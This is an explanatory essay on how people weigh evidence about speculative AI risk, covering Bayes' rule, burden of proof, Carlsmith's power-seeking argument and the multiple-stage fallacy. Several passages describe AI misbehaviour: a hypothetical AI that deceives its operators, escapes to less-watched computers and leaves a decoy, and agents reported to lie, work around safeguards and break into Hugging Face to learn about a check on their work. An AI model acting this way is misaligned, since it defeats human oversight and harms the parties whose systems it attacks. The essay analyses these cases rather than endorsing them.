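# Standards of evidence in disputes about speculative technology risk

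## What the disagreement is about, and the terms it needs

A speculative risk is a possible harm that nobody has observed but that people infer from an argument, an analogy or a model. Such a risk may or may not be real. Physicists have argued about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and biologists about whether engineered bacteria could start an epidemic, but most of the argument today is about artificial intelligence (AI). Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, calls it fortunate that there is so little empirical evidence on AI catastrophes, presumably because the clearest evidence would be a catastrophe. Without such evidence, people who disagree about the danger tend to disagree first about the standard of evidence, which is the stated or tacit rule for what kind of support a claim needs, and how much, before people should believe it or act on it.

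A good example is *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a late 2025 debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Tegmark, of MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. The institute had called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable.

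Ball and Tegmark agreed on a good deal. Ball granted that the laws of physics do not rule out AI systems that could seriously endanger people. He expected that by about 2030 some system would have largely solved mathematics and would write code better than anyone alive. But he had not seen "persuasive evidence for extinction", and in particular no account of the mechanism that would cause it. Tegmark replied that of course nobody has seen an extinction, or there would be no debate. He objected that most scientists in the field have no idea how to keep something so much smarter than people under control. Ball saw no good evidence of danger and Tegmark saw none of safety, so both could be right about the evidence.

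*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagreed about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts, which seems to be the usual pattern. The study used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. It then compared the two sides' arguments. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the present state of the technology and both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are not a sample of all experts, and the models had to reconstruct many premises that speakers never voiced, including about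 two in five of the evaluative ones. If people leave their values unspoken that often, they probably leave their standards of evidence unspoken too.

### Belief, scientific authority and action

The disagreement arises partly because disputants confuse three questions: what to believe, what anyone can assert with the authority of science, and what to do. The answers can differ without contradiction. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet. A careful reader at the time could have thought him probably right, but no scientific body could have announced the result as established, and none did for many decades. Whether to burn less coal depended on what coal was worth as well as on the physics.

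People can believe a claim to different degrees, and can base that belief on anything relevant, including hunches about whom to trust. But asserting a claim in the name of science requires a cut-off for how much uncertainty is acceptable. More evidence reduces the uncertainty but cannot determine that cut-off, as the encyclopedia-style survey *Inductive Risk* explains. Some philosophers conclude that scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, which uses research on neonicotinoid insecticides as its case, argues against this for statements to the general public, from which it would exclude moral and political values.

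Acting on a claim may require less evidence than asserting it. In *The Politics of Certainty*, John holds that policy-makers should sometimes act on claims that science has not established, but that procedural fairness may give them reason to be very reluctant to do so. Fairness is plausibly relevant because a law also binds people who reject the reasoning behind it.

In real disputes, people slide between the three. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes an open letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, from Representative Zoe Lofgren and others, and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the bill. Between them, Newsom and the letter's signatories ask for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". This applies the bar for scientific assertion to action. It may be the right bar, but using it for action needs a separate argument. People can make the opposite mistake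 just as easily, when they have good reason to prepare for a harm and begin to talk as though science had shown the harm to be likely.

People use the word "evidence" in two senses. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* complains of a "thorough lack of any evidence" behind many forecasts that human-level AI is near, and explains that it means evidence as in evidence-based policy. Probability theory uses a much broader sense, in which evidence for a claim is any observation that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. "There is no evidence" may well be true in the narrow sense but will sound absurd to a listener who takes it in the broad sense.

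### Bayes' rule in odds form

The broad sense has an exact form, which shows how two people can agree about the evidence and disagree about the conclusion. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule then reads:

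P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)]

In words, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a laboratory test gives a worrying result, and two people agree that the result is ten times as probable if a certain technology is dangerous as if it is harmless. One of them started with odds of danger of 1:99, a probability of 1%, so her new odds are 10:99, or about 9%. The other started at 1:3, or 25%, and moves to 10:3, or about 77%. Although they interpret the evidence identically, she can reasonably still think the technology is probably safe, while he can reasonably conclude that it is probably dangerous.

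More evidence would bring them closer together. A second result of the same strength, independent of the first, would move them to about 50% and 97%, and a third to about 91% and 99.7%. In much of science, people with different priors come to agree this way. With a speculative risk, strong, independent results tend to run out while the two are still far apart.

The starting gap can also be far wider than in this example. Asked for the probability of doom, Ball said something like 0.01%, and Tegmark said over 90% if AI remains without safety standards like those for drugs. At face value, moving from the first figure to the second would take a likelihood ratio of about 90,000. The figures deserve some caution because Ball was talking about AI systems seizing control and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark was talking about humans losing control, which is a broader event. Ball also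 later wrote that he had made his number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate with notes by another host.

No evidence can move a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. Ball accepted that an intellectually honest person can't say zero. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun's level of worry, and having no worry is compatible with assigning extinction a very small probability.

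Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we should expect to have seen no disaster caused by one, whether or not such a machine would be dangerous. The likelihood ratio for this absence is therefore 1, and under the rule the odds stay the same. Any evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the behaviour of existing systems, and people often disagree about the likelihood ratio for that evidence as well as about the prior.

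The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, for example, disagree about what progress in AI shows about the risk to humanity. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writes that the two agree on almost everything, and that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. His later essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI extinguishing humanity between one in five and one in three. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, writes that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that he knows of no compelling reason for progress to stop just short of the human level. Pinker thinks of any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A better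 GPT is therefore rather weak evidence about a machine that could overpower humanity on Pinker's view, but much stronger evidence on Alexander's.

### Who has to make the case

When the evidence doesn't settle a dispute, much depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply the argument or lose by default. Tegmark would place it on the companies, which would have to satisfy independent experts that a system is safe enough before releasing it. He compares this to nuclear power, where he says a reactor's builder must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball places the burden on the would-be regulators, and speaks of a "high burden of proof" for any top-down regime. He also objected that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about the parts, such as whether a turbine conforms to a technical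 standard, rather than proof that its plane will never crash. Tegmark accepted this, since he was asking for a bound on the risk. They still disagreed about whether anyone can write such statements for a technology as general as AI, and about who loses if nobody can.

People often assign the burden of proof without noticing. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes an implicit sense among machine-learning researchers that "the default is everything going well" until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the burden on those who deny the risk. He writes that many people who feel certain that there is no danger "offer no convincing chain of reasoning", and he thinks this kind of uncertainty should lead to precaution. For a speculative risk, who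 carries the burden can matter more than any single finding, because the side without it wins by default while the evidence is limited.

### False alarm and missed danger

Any rule for acting on a warning can lead to a false alarm, where people act against a harm that would never have come, or a missed danger, where they fail to act against one that does come. Only better evidence reduces both errors; with the same evidence, a lower bar for acting means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and a higher bar does the reverse.

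The person who ended at odds of 10:99 could act on every warning of that strength or ignore them all. If her odds are well judged, acting on them all will produce 99 false alarms in every 109 warnings, and ignoring them all will produce 10 missed dangers. To judge which policy is better, she has to know how bad each kind of error is as well as the probability.

False alarms can do serious harm. Ball's main worry was that early rules lock in early assumptions. Drug trials, for instance, measure average results over large populations, and he thinks this works very badly for treatments designed for a single patient. He also expected established interests to use a licensing system to block useful AI on grounds such as job losses, and he thought licensing could help a small group hold power over everyone else. If he is right about the last point, the harm from a false alarm might also be hard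 to undo.

People usually respond to a missed danger by learning from it, which works only if the first failure leaves someone able to learn and enough time to change course. Ball said that in the normal American sequence, people build a technology and gain experience with it, some harms appear, the courts deal with them, and standards follow. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars, where seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits came after people had died. An existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, would leave no one able to learn from it and no time to change course. Compensation would fail too, and Ball conceded that liability law is no help if everyone is dead. Tegmark thinks that as technology grows more powerful, learning from mistakes eventually goes from a good strategy to a bad one. In his view, hydrogen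 bombs are already past that point and superintelligence is well past it.

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is about whether AI is past that point. In the arguments that Koçak and colleagues extracted, LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, as he thinks they have with earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy holds that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from an existential failure.

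Deciding which warnings deserve action requires more than showing that the harm would be irreversible, because one can say of any imagined catastrophe that it would be too late to learn from it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful. They also point out that governments have to prioritise, and do not worry much about an alien invasion, for example.

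### Four standards

People have proposed four main ways to draw that line. Some rely on checkable evidence, and count a claim only as far as other people can test it, whatever those people believed beforehand. Others rely on causal reasoning, and hold that a sound argument from known mechanisms can show a danger before anyone has met an instance of it. A third group starts from the historical record of how earlier technologies, and earlier warnings about them, turned out. A fourth group looks to the stakes, and requires less proof as the possible harm grows. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, for example, treats even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive as enough to justify precautions.

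Most people mix several kinds of argument. Ball asked for causal reasoning when he asked for a mechanism, but he argued from history when he said that computers, the internet and software had all done well without a regulator of the kind Tegmark wanted. Tegmark reasoned from causes when he described machines that build more machines and no longer need people, and from the stakes when he said that for some technologies one mistake is too many. But he wanted the companies to provide numbers that independent experts could check.

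## The case for demanding evidence that others can check

A person can demand checkable evidence and still think a danger quite likely. She may find the argument for the danger convincing, and even choose a career because of it, but hold that nobody should pass a law based on that argument until doubters have had a chance to test it. Her standard is mostly about how people who begin with very different views can come to agree, and about what a government may use to justify coercion.

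### Reasons owed to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor make the political case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. People can't opt out of a law, so a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to them, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because readers can ignore them. The argument rests on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict freedom because of contested beliefs that a reasonable person could reject.

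Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the more burdensome a policy is, the more explanation policymakers owe, especially when the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The burden would fall on the people and companies who stand to gain from open models, and they can fairly ask why a speculative future risk requires this sacrifice of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts of AI catastrophe are reliable, but they do not object to them as academic work or as an aid to private decisions.

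This is a strong argument against acting on hunches, or on numbers with no reasoning behind them. It is weaker against a speculative argument whose steps are all stated, since citizens can examine arguments as well as data. The principle also covers only one kind of imposition. A company that releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could ask for reasons too.

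### Science compared to a court

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has a good deal of sympathy for their essay. She explained why in a 2026 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, subtitled "Will we agree about AI risks in time?"

Cotra compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumours about where the defendant was and impressions that he looks shifty, although both may be good evidence in the Bayesian sense. Science has similarly conservative rules, and they slow it down, because an ideal reasoner would use all the evidence and reach the truth sooner. Cotra defends the rules on the ground that everyone has biases and conflicts of interest. Outsiders can't easily verify a researcher's good character, but they can verify that the researcher registered an analysis plan in advance or that another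 laboratory reproduced the result.

At its best, this process yields facts with likelihood ratios so large that priors hardly matter. Cotra thinks people will never agree about subtle questions of priors, so a process that lets them at least agree about the overwhelming evidence is valuable.

She also worries about who would use looser rules. She guesses that if governments relaxed the link between policy and science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully. Strict courts get some cases wrong because they are strict, but she doubts that a looser court would be quick and reliable. It would probably give the state more room to punish people it finds inconvenient. This is all a guess about politics, but it is plausible, because a rule that admits good speculative arguments will also admit bad ones that look much the same to an official.

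Claims that go beyond the evidence can also damage the cause they are meant to serve. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and is worried about the technology, recalls that some of the least sensible people in the debate became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and he thinks a backlash was inevitable.

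The comparison with courts has a limit, because courts apply different standards of proof to different decisions. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, most civil claims need only be more probable than not, and a judge can sign a search warrant on weaker evidence still. The comparison therefore supports strict rules for declaring a fact established, but it would also support letting a regulator take milder steps, such as an inspection, on weaker evidence.

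### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Without such rules, people can slide from a possibility to a demand without noticing. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007), a philosopher of science, traced this slide through debates about nanotechnology, which engineers matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and about human enhancement technologies. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But he thinks people shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however remote its chance of success. He quotes no one who goes quite that far. The closest is Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing and sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

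A better documented example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002, paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they managed 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. The minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress the speed might approach that of natural speech by 2020. A straight line through the two figures gives only about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. Progress would have to be exponential to get anywhere near speech. Nordmann complains that the minutes neither claimed that the trend would hold nor questioned it.

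He recommends distinguishing what is physically possible (anything the laws of nature allow) from what is technically possible (what people can build). When Ball granted that physics does not rule out dangerous AI systems, he conceded only that they are physically possible.

Nordmann's treatment of AI has aged less well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring equal probability from uncertainty, and compared this to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. But people can consider a possibility without thinking it as likely as its opposite. Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible", which few people who work on AI would say today.

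His other main argument is that ethical concern is scarce, so concern about remote futures leaves less for the present. He would rather people looked at deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' movements and moods. The same complaint is common in disputes about AI, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls it the Distraction Argument.

The history of nanotechnology gives this some support. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a scenario in which self-replicating machines turn the world into "grey goo". The scenario dominated public perception of the field for so long that he came to regret the term. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, think it likely that grey goo took up attention that ethicists could have given to more substantive questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic. They do not measure how much attention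 it took, or show that the other questions would have received it.

King and colleagues also describe a case that points the other way. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, imagined a patient in 2010 whose genetic tests would determine which preventive drugs to take. Medicine had not got that far by 2010. But the project had put 5% of its budget into ethical, legal and social questions, and they judge that this early work helped people draw up suitable guidelines and laws even though the expected timescales were wrong.

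The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a red herring. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, even if it is not current or the most likely to arise. If an outcome would be severe enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for it even when it is highly unlikely. She also thought that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Her reply seems right as a defence of speculative topics, but it doesn't excuse the slide from "if" to "then", because anyone who weighs an outcome's severity against its probability has to keep track of the probability.

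### The demand for falsifiability

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, presents a more combative version of the standard. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the fear that AI will kill everyone non-scientific, and asks "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Andreessen also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

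Koçak and colleagues reconstructed a fuller version of the argument from his interview with Lex Fridman. In outline, it runs:

1. Arguments for existential risk from AI offer no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
2. Claims with those defects are religious speculation rather than science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
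4. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine a machine that can destroy the world but that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail.
5. The arguments are therefore unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

Much of this argument depends on the third step, which is a claim about priors. If the prior is very low, Bayes' rule requires a very large likelihood ratio. But the two sides disagree about whether the prior should be that low. Andreessen never stated the premise that the claim is extraordinary, so the language models that reconstructed his argument had to supply it. The second step may be right about what counts as science, but an unscientific claim can still be true.

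The first step is partly right. "Some AI system will one day destroy humanity" is unfalsifiable, because no number of safe years would refute it. Adding a deadline makes it falsifiable, but if the prediction came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Testing the steps that are supposed to lead to the disaster is more useful.

Koçak and colleagues set Andreessen's argument beside one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In his account, an AI system becomes able to deceive its operators, finds security holes, moves to computers that people watch less closely, and improves itself there until it is smart enough to kill everyone. Researchers can already test whether existing systems deceive people or find security holes.

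A detailed pathway does not show that events would follow it. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes this objection to *AI 2027*, which combines a science-fiction story with predictive models. A story is not evidence in itself, and someone can always write another with a different ending.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence. They acknowledge that their classification has no separate category for such disputes. Their finding that the two sides disagree mainly about forecasts and causes may therefore understate how often people argue about standards of evidence.

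### When absence of evidence counts

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI would conceal its escape and leave a decoy behind. A sceptic may see this as a ready-made excuse for having no evidence, but it could also be a reasonable inference about what a capable system with something to hide would do. How much the absence of evidence should reassure us depends on how likely that absence would be if the danger were real.

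Suppose a person thinks a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1:4. She looks for a warning sign that a harmless technology would never produce, and finds nothing. If her search would miss a real danger 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and her new odds of 0.9:4 give a probability of about 18%. If it would miss a real danger only 10% of the time, the odds fall to 0.1:4, or about 2%. She could report "no evidence of danger" in both cases, but the second result is much stronger evidence of safety. She would need about 22 independent searches of the first kind to lower her probability as much as one of the second kind.

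Someone who believes that a real danger would always stay hidden needs a good independent reason for that belief, because she could never learn from a failed search that she was wrong.

Early statements about Covid-19 show how misleading the phrase "no evidence" can be on its own. On 14 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) relayed on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. Only 41 cases had been confirmed, and the outbreak had been public knowledge for about two weeks. Such a small, early investigation could easily miss transmission between people, so its result should have changed people's views very little. Human-to-human transmission was also already plausible, because a related coronavirus had spread that way in the SARS epidemic of 2003. Also on 14 January, a WHO official told reporters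 that limited transmission, mainly within families, was possible. Chinese officials confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January.

The statement may have accurately reported what investigators had established, but it was a mistake to hear it as "there is evidence of no transmission". Almost the same words would have been very reassuring if investigators had followed hundreds of patients' close contacts for several weeks and found no infections.

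### The cost in time

Nordmann's model of a well-founded concern is global warming. The public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for remedies. But he was describing the end of a long process. Cotra points out that Arrhenius published his estimate of warming in 1896, probably about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus and 94 years before the first report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For most of that time, anyone who waited for science to establish the claim would have put off accepting something true.

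The argument for strict rules is that any rule loose enough to admit Arrhenius's speculation about warming in 1896 would also have admitted many claims that are now forgotten. We remember his because it turned out to be right. Believing him early would not necessarily have led to early action either, since he expected the warming to be slow and rather welcome.

With AI there may be much less time. Cotra thinks the conservative rules she defends have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology is changing faster than researchers can build a well-grounded picture of it. She cites a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make open-source developers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, the design broke down because developers were so afraid of being assigned normal tasks without AI that they dropped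 out or changed what they worked on. The trial measured productivity rather than danger, but it shows how quickly a careful result can go out of date and how the technology can undermine the experiment meant to measure it.

She is still fairly hopeful about research on the risks. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human in the loop, and all three have since happened. There are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete a task. She doesn't expect evidence as strong as that linking tobacco to lung cancer, but she thinks scientists could agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time.

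Cotra has since helped to produce some evidence of this kind. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), she and two other investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts from an operation in which 1,200 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They found that the agents had broken in to gather information about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. Ten years ago, people could only have argued about what AI agents would do and why. But the investigators had to work on OpenAI's premises, for six days over three visits, and other researchers can't fully check their conclusions without similar access.

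## The case for reasoning from causes, and how far to trust a long argument

Arrhenius reasoned from causes when he predicted in 1896 that burning coal would warm the planet, because he had no past case to go on. Physicists already knew that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and he estimated the effect of adding more of it. People who favour causal reasoning think this is often the best way to judge a new danger, because someone who understands what drives a process may foresee changes that can't be predicted from its past behaviour.

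Suppose a tap adds a litre of water an hour to an empty tank that holds 100 litres. The floor stays dry for 100 hours, and someone who looks only at the floor will probably grow more confident every hour that it will stay dry. A Ponzi scheme misleads people in much the same way, because it pays its investors on time until it collapses. Someone who also knows the tap's flow and the tank's size can predict when the floor will get wet, but she may be wrong if the tank has a drain she hasn't noticed.

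A causal argument counts as evidence under Bayes' rule if it is easier to build a convincing argument for a real danger than for an imaginary one. Suppose 80% of arguments for real dangers survive careful criticism, and 20% of arguments for imaginary ones do. An argument that survives then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and should raise a reader's estimate of the danger's probability from 1% to about 4%. If clever people can defend almost anything, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should hardly change. Much of the disagreement about causal arguments is about this ratio, which is very hard to measure.

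### Carlsmith's argument about AI that seeks power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes one of the most careful arguments of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He begins with a common analogy. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control a good deal about how they build AI.

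The main causal claim is that a system that makes plans to achieve an objective has a reason to gain and keep power, almost whatever the objective is. It will usually do better with more money, computers and influence, and it will usually do badly if someone switches it off. Carlsmith thinks this would make it different from other technological dangers such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

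He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He then sets out six steps to a catastrophe by 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
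|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
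| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40% reduce the total most. The first is the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith worries that developers search for systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at, but he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems before release. The second is the loss of human power. He notes that $1 trillion in damage equals only about six Hurricane Katrinas, and that people might well respond effectively after damage on that scale.

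Carlsmith calls the total of about 5% highly unstable. When he put in low and high estimates for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. That increase need not reflect a large change of mind, because adding ten percentage points to the steps at 65% and 80%, and five to the steps at 40%, would almost double the total. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This claim is broader than the original one and has no deadline, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

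An argument in this form makes it easy for a critic to say where she disagrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the claim about incentives, which supports the third and fourth rows of the table. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even most bank robbers don't want to rule the world. Carlsmith's conclusion requires AI systems that would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments show only that power would be useful to them.

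Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove more, using a simple model in which an agent can switch itself off or go to places that leave it more options. Most ways of shuffling the values it gives to outcomes make it favour staying on, roughly because being off is only one of many outcomes. Thorstad replies that we learn little about which goals an agent will have by counting the possible ones. For example, he says, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options hardly makes him more likely to harm her.

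This seems a good objection to the theorems, but Thorstad's evidence about real systems is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But what a model says about an imaginary case may differ from what an agent does during a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about a check on their work illustrate this, though they did not come close to trying to disempower humanity, the extreme behaviour that Thorstad doubts. A reader who agreed with him enough to halve Carlsmith's numbers for both steps would get about 1.3%.

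### Why long arguments tend to fail

Many people distrust any long argument, whatever its steps. If an argument has six steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are right is 26%. At 60% a step, it is 5%. A reader can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to think the conclusion is false.

Carlsmith feels some of this distrust himself. His scenario seems to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he feels that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also notes that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for being worried about AI. Sceptics tend to give a long argument less weight than worried people do, perhaps partly because they take such doubts more seriously.

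But multiplying probabilities can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He had earlier called this the Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy, because people who have learned not to rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts may be especially prone to it.

His main example comes from Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put the chance of nomination at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%,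 according to Arbital's online reference article *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump won the nomination.

### What can go wrong when people multiply

The rule for two steps is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A has already happened. Silver should have estimated the chance of passing a late stage for a candidate who had already surprised everyone several times, and who was therefore probably stronger than he looked at the start.

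An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%. But his chance of passing all six is about 27%, because if he is strong he will probably keep winning. Multiplying the six 50% figures would give an estimate too low by a factor of 17. After four wins he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two stages is about 81%, which is close to what market prices implied.

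Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities. Arbital suggests that the difficulty is psychological, and that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens. Carlsmith wrote each of his steps as a conditional probability, which avoids the formal mistake, but he worries that he may not have fully imagined the earlier steps coming true.

Some stages on a list may also be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Carlsmith's steps have the same weakness, which is partly why he treats his total as a lower bound. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't quite fit his steps.

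An outcome may also have several routes to it. A route with six steps, each 80% likely, has a 26% chance of leading to the outcome. If there are three such routes, independent of each other, the chance that at least one leads to the outcome is about 60%. A critic who shows that one route is improbable may therefore have shown little about how likely the outcome is.

Lastly, people tend to give middling probabilities, which makes the conclusion of a long argument seem far less likely. If an argument has six steps at 95% each, its conclusion gets 74%. A forecaster who gives each step 80% instead, because 95% sounds overconfident, lowers that to 26%.

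It isn't clear how much any of this explains Silver's mistake. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports Silver's own view that the biggest problem was basing the early forecasts on "subjective odds" instead of a statistical model. If so, the stages may have done little more than present a number he already believed. Sam Wang, who made his own forecasts from polls, thinks the data pointed clearly to Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, also doubts Silver's later suggestion that he should have started at 10% to 12%. That figure is high enough to be less embarrassing and low enough to stay credible, and Wang suspects nobody would have heard about it if Trump had lost. The mistake also concerns only one forecast, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes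 happen.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this style of reasoning, which goes too far. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and the mistakes are all in what people put into it. Jeff Kaufman had used a similar method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky used his estimate as another example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before building the model, what probability would make him sign up. He thinks the method is useful because it makes people think through the steps of something very uncertain.

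A simple check is to estimate the conclusion directly and compare it with the product of the steps' probabilities. The forecasting company Good Judgment did something like this when it asked superforecasters, people selected for excellent records in forecasting short-term world events, to assess Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that their overall probability was 1%. Their median answers for the six steps, however, multiply to only about 0.2%. This looks like an example of the fallacy, though it could be partly because medians need not multiply correctly even if every forecaster is consistent.

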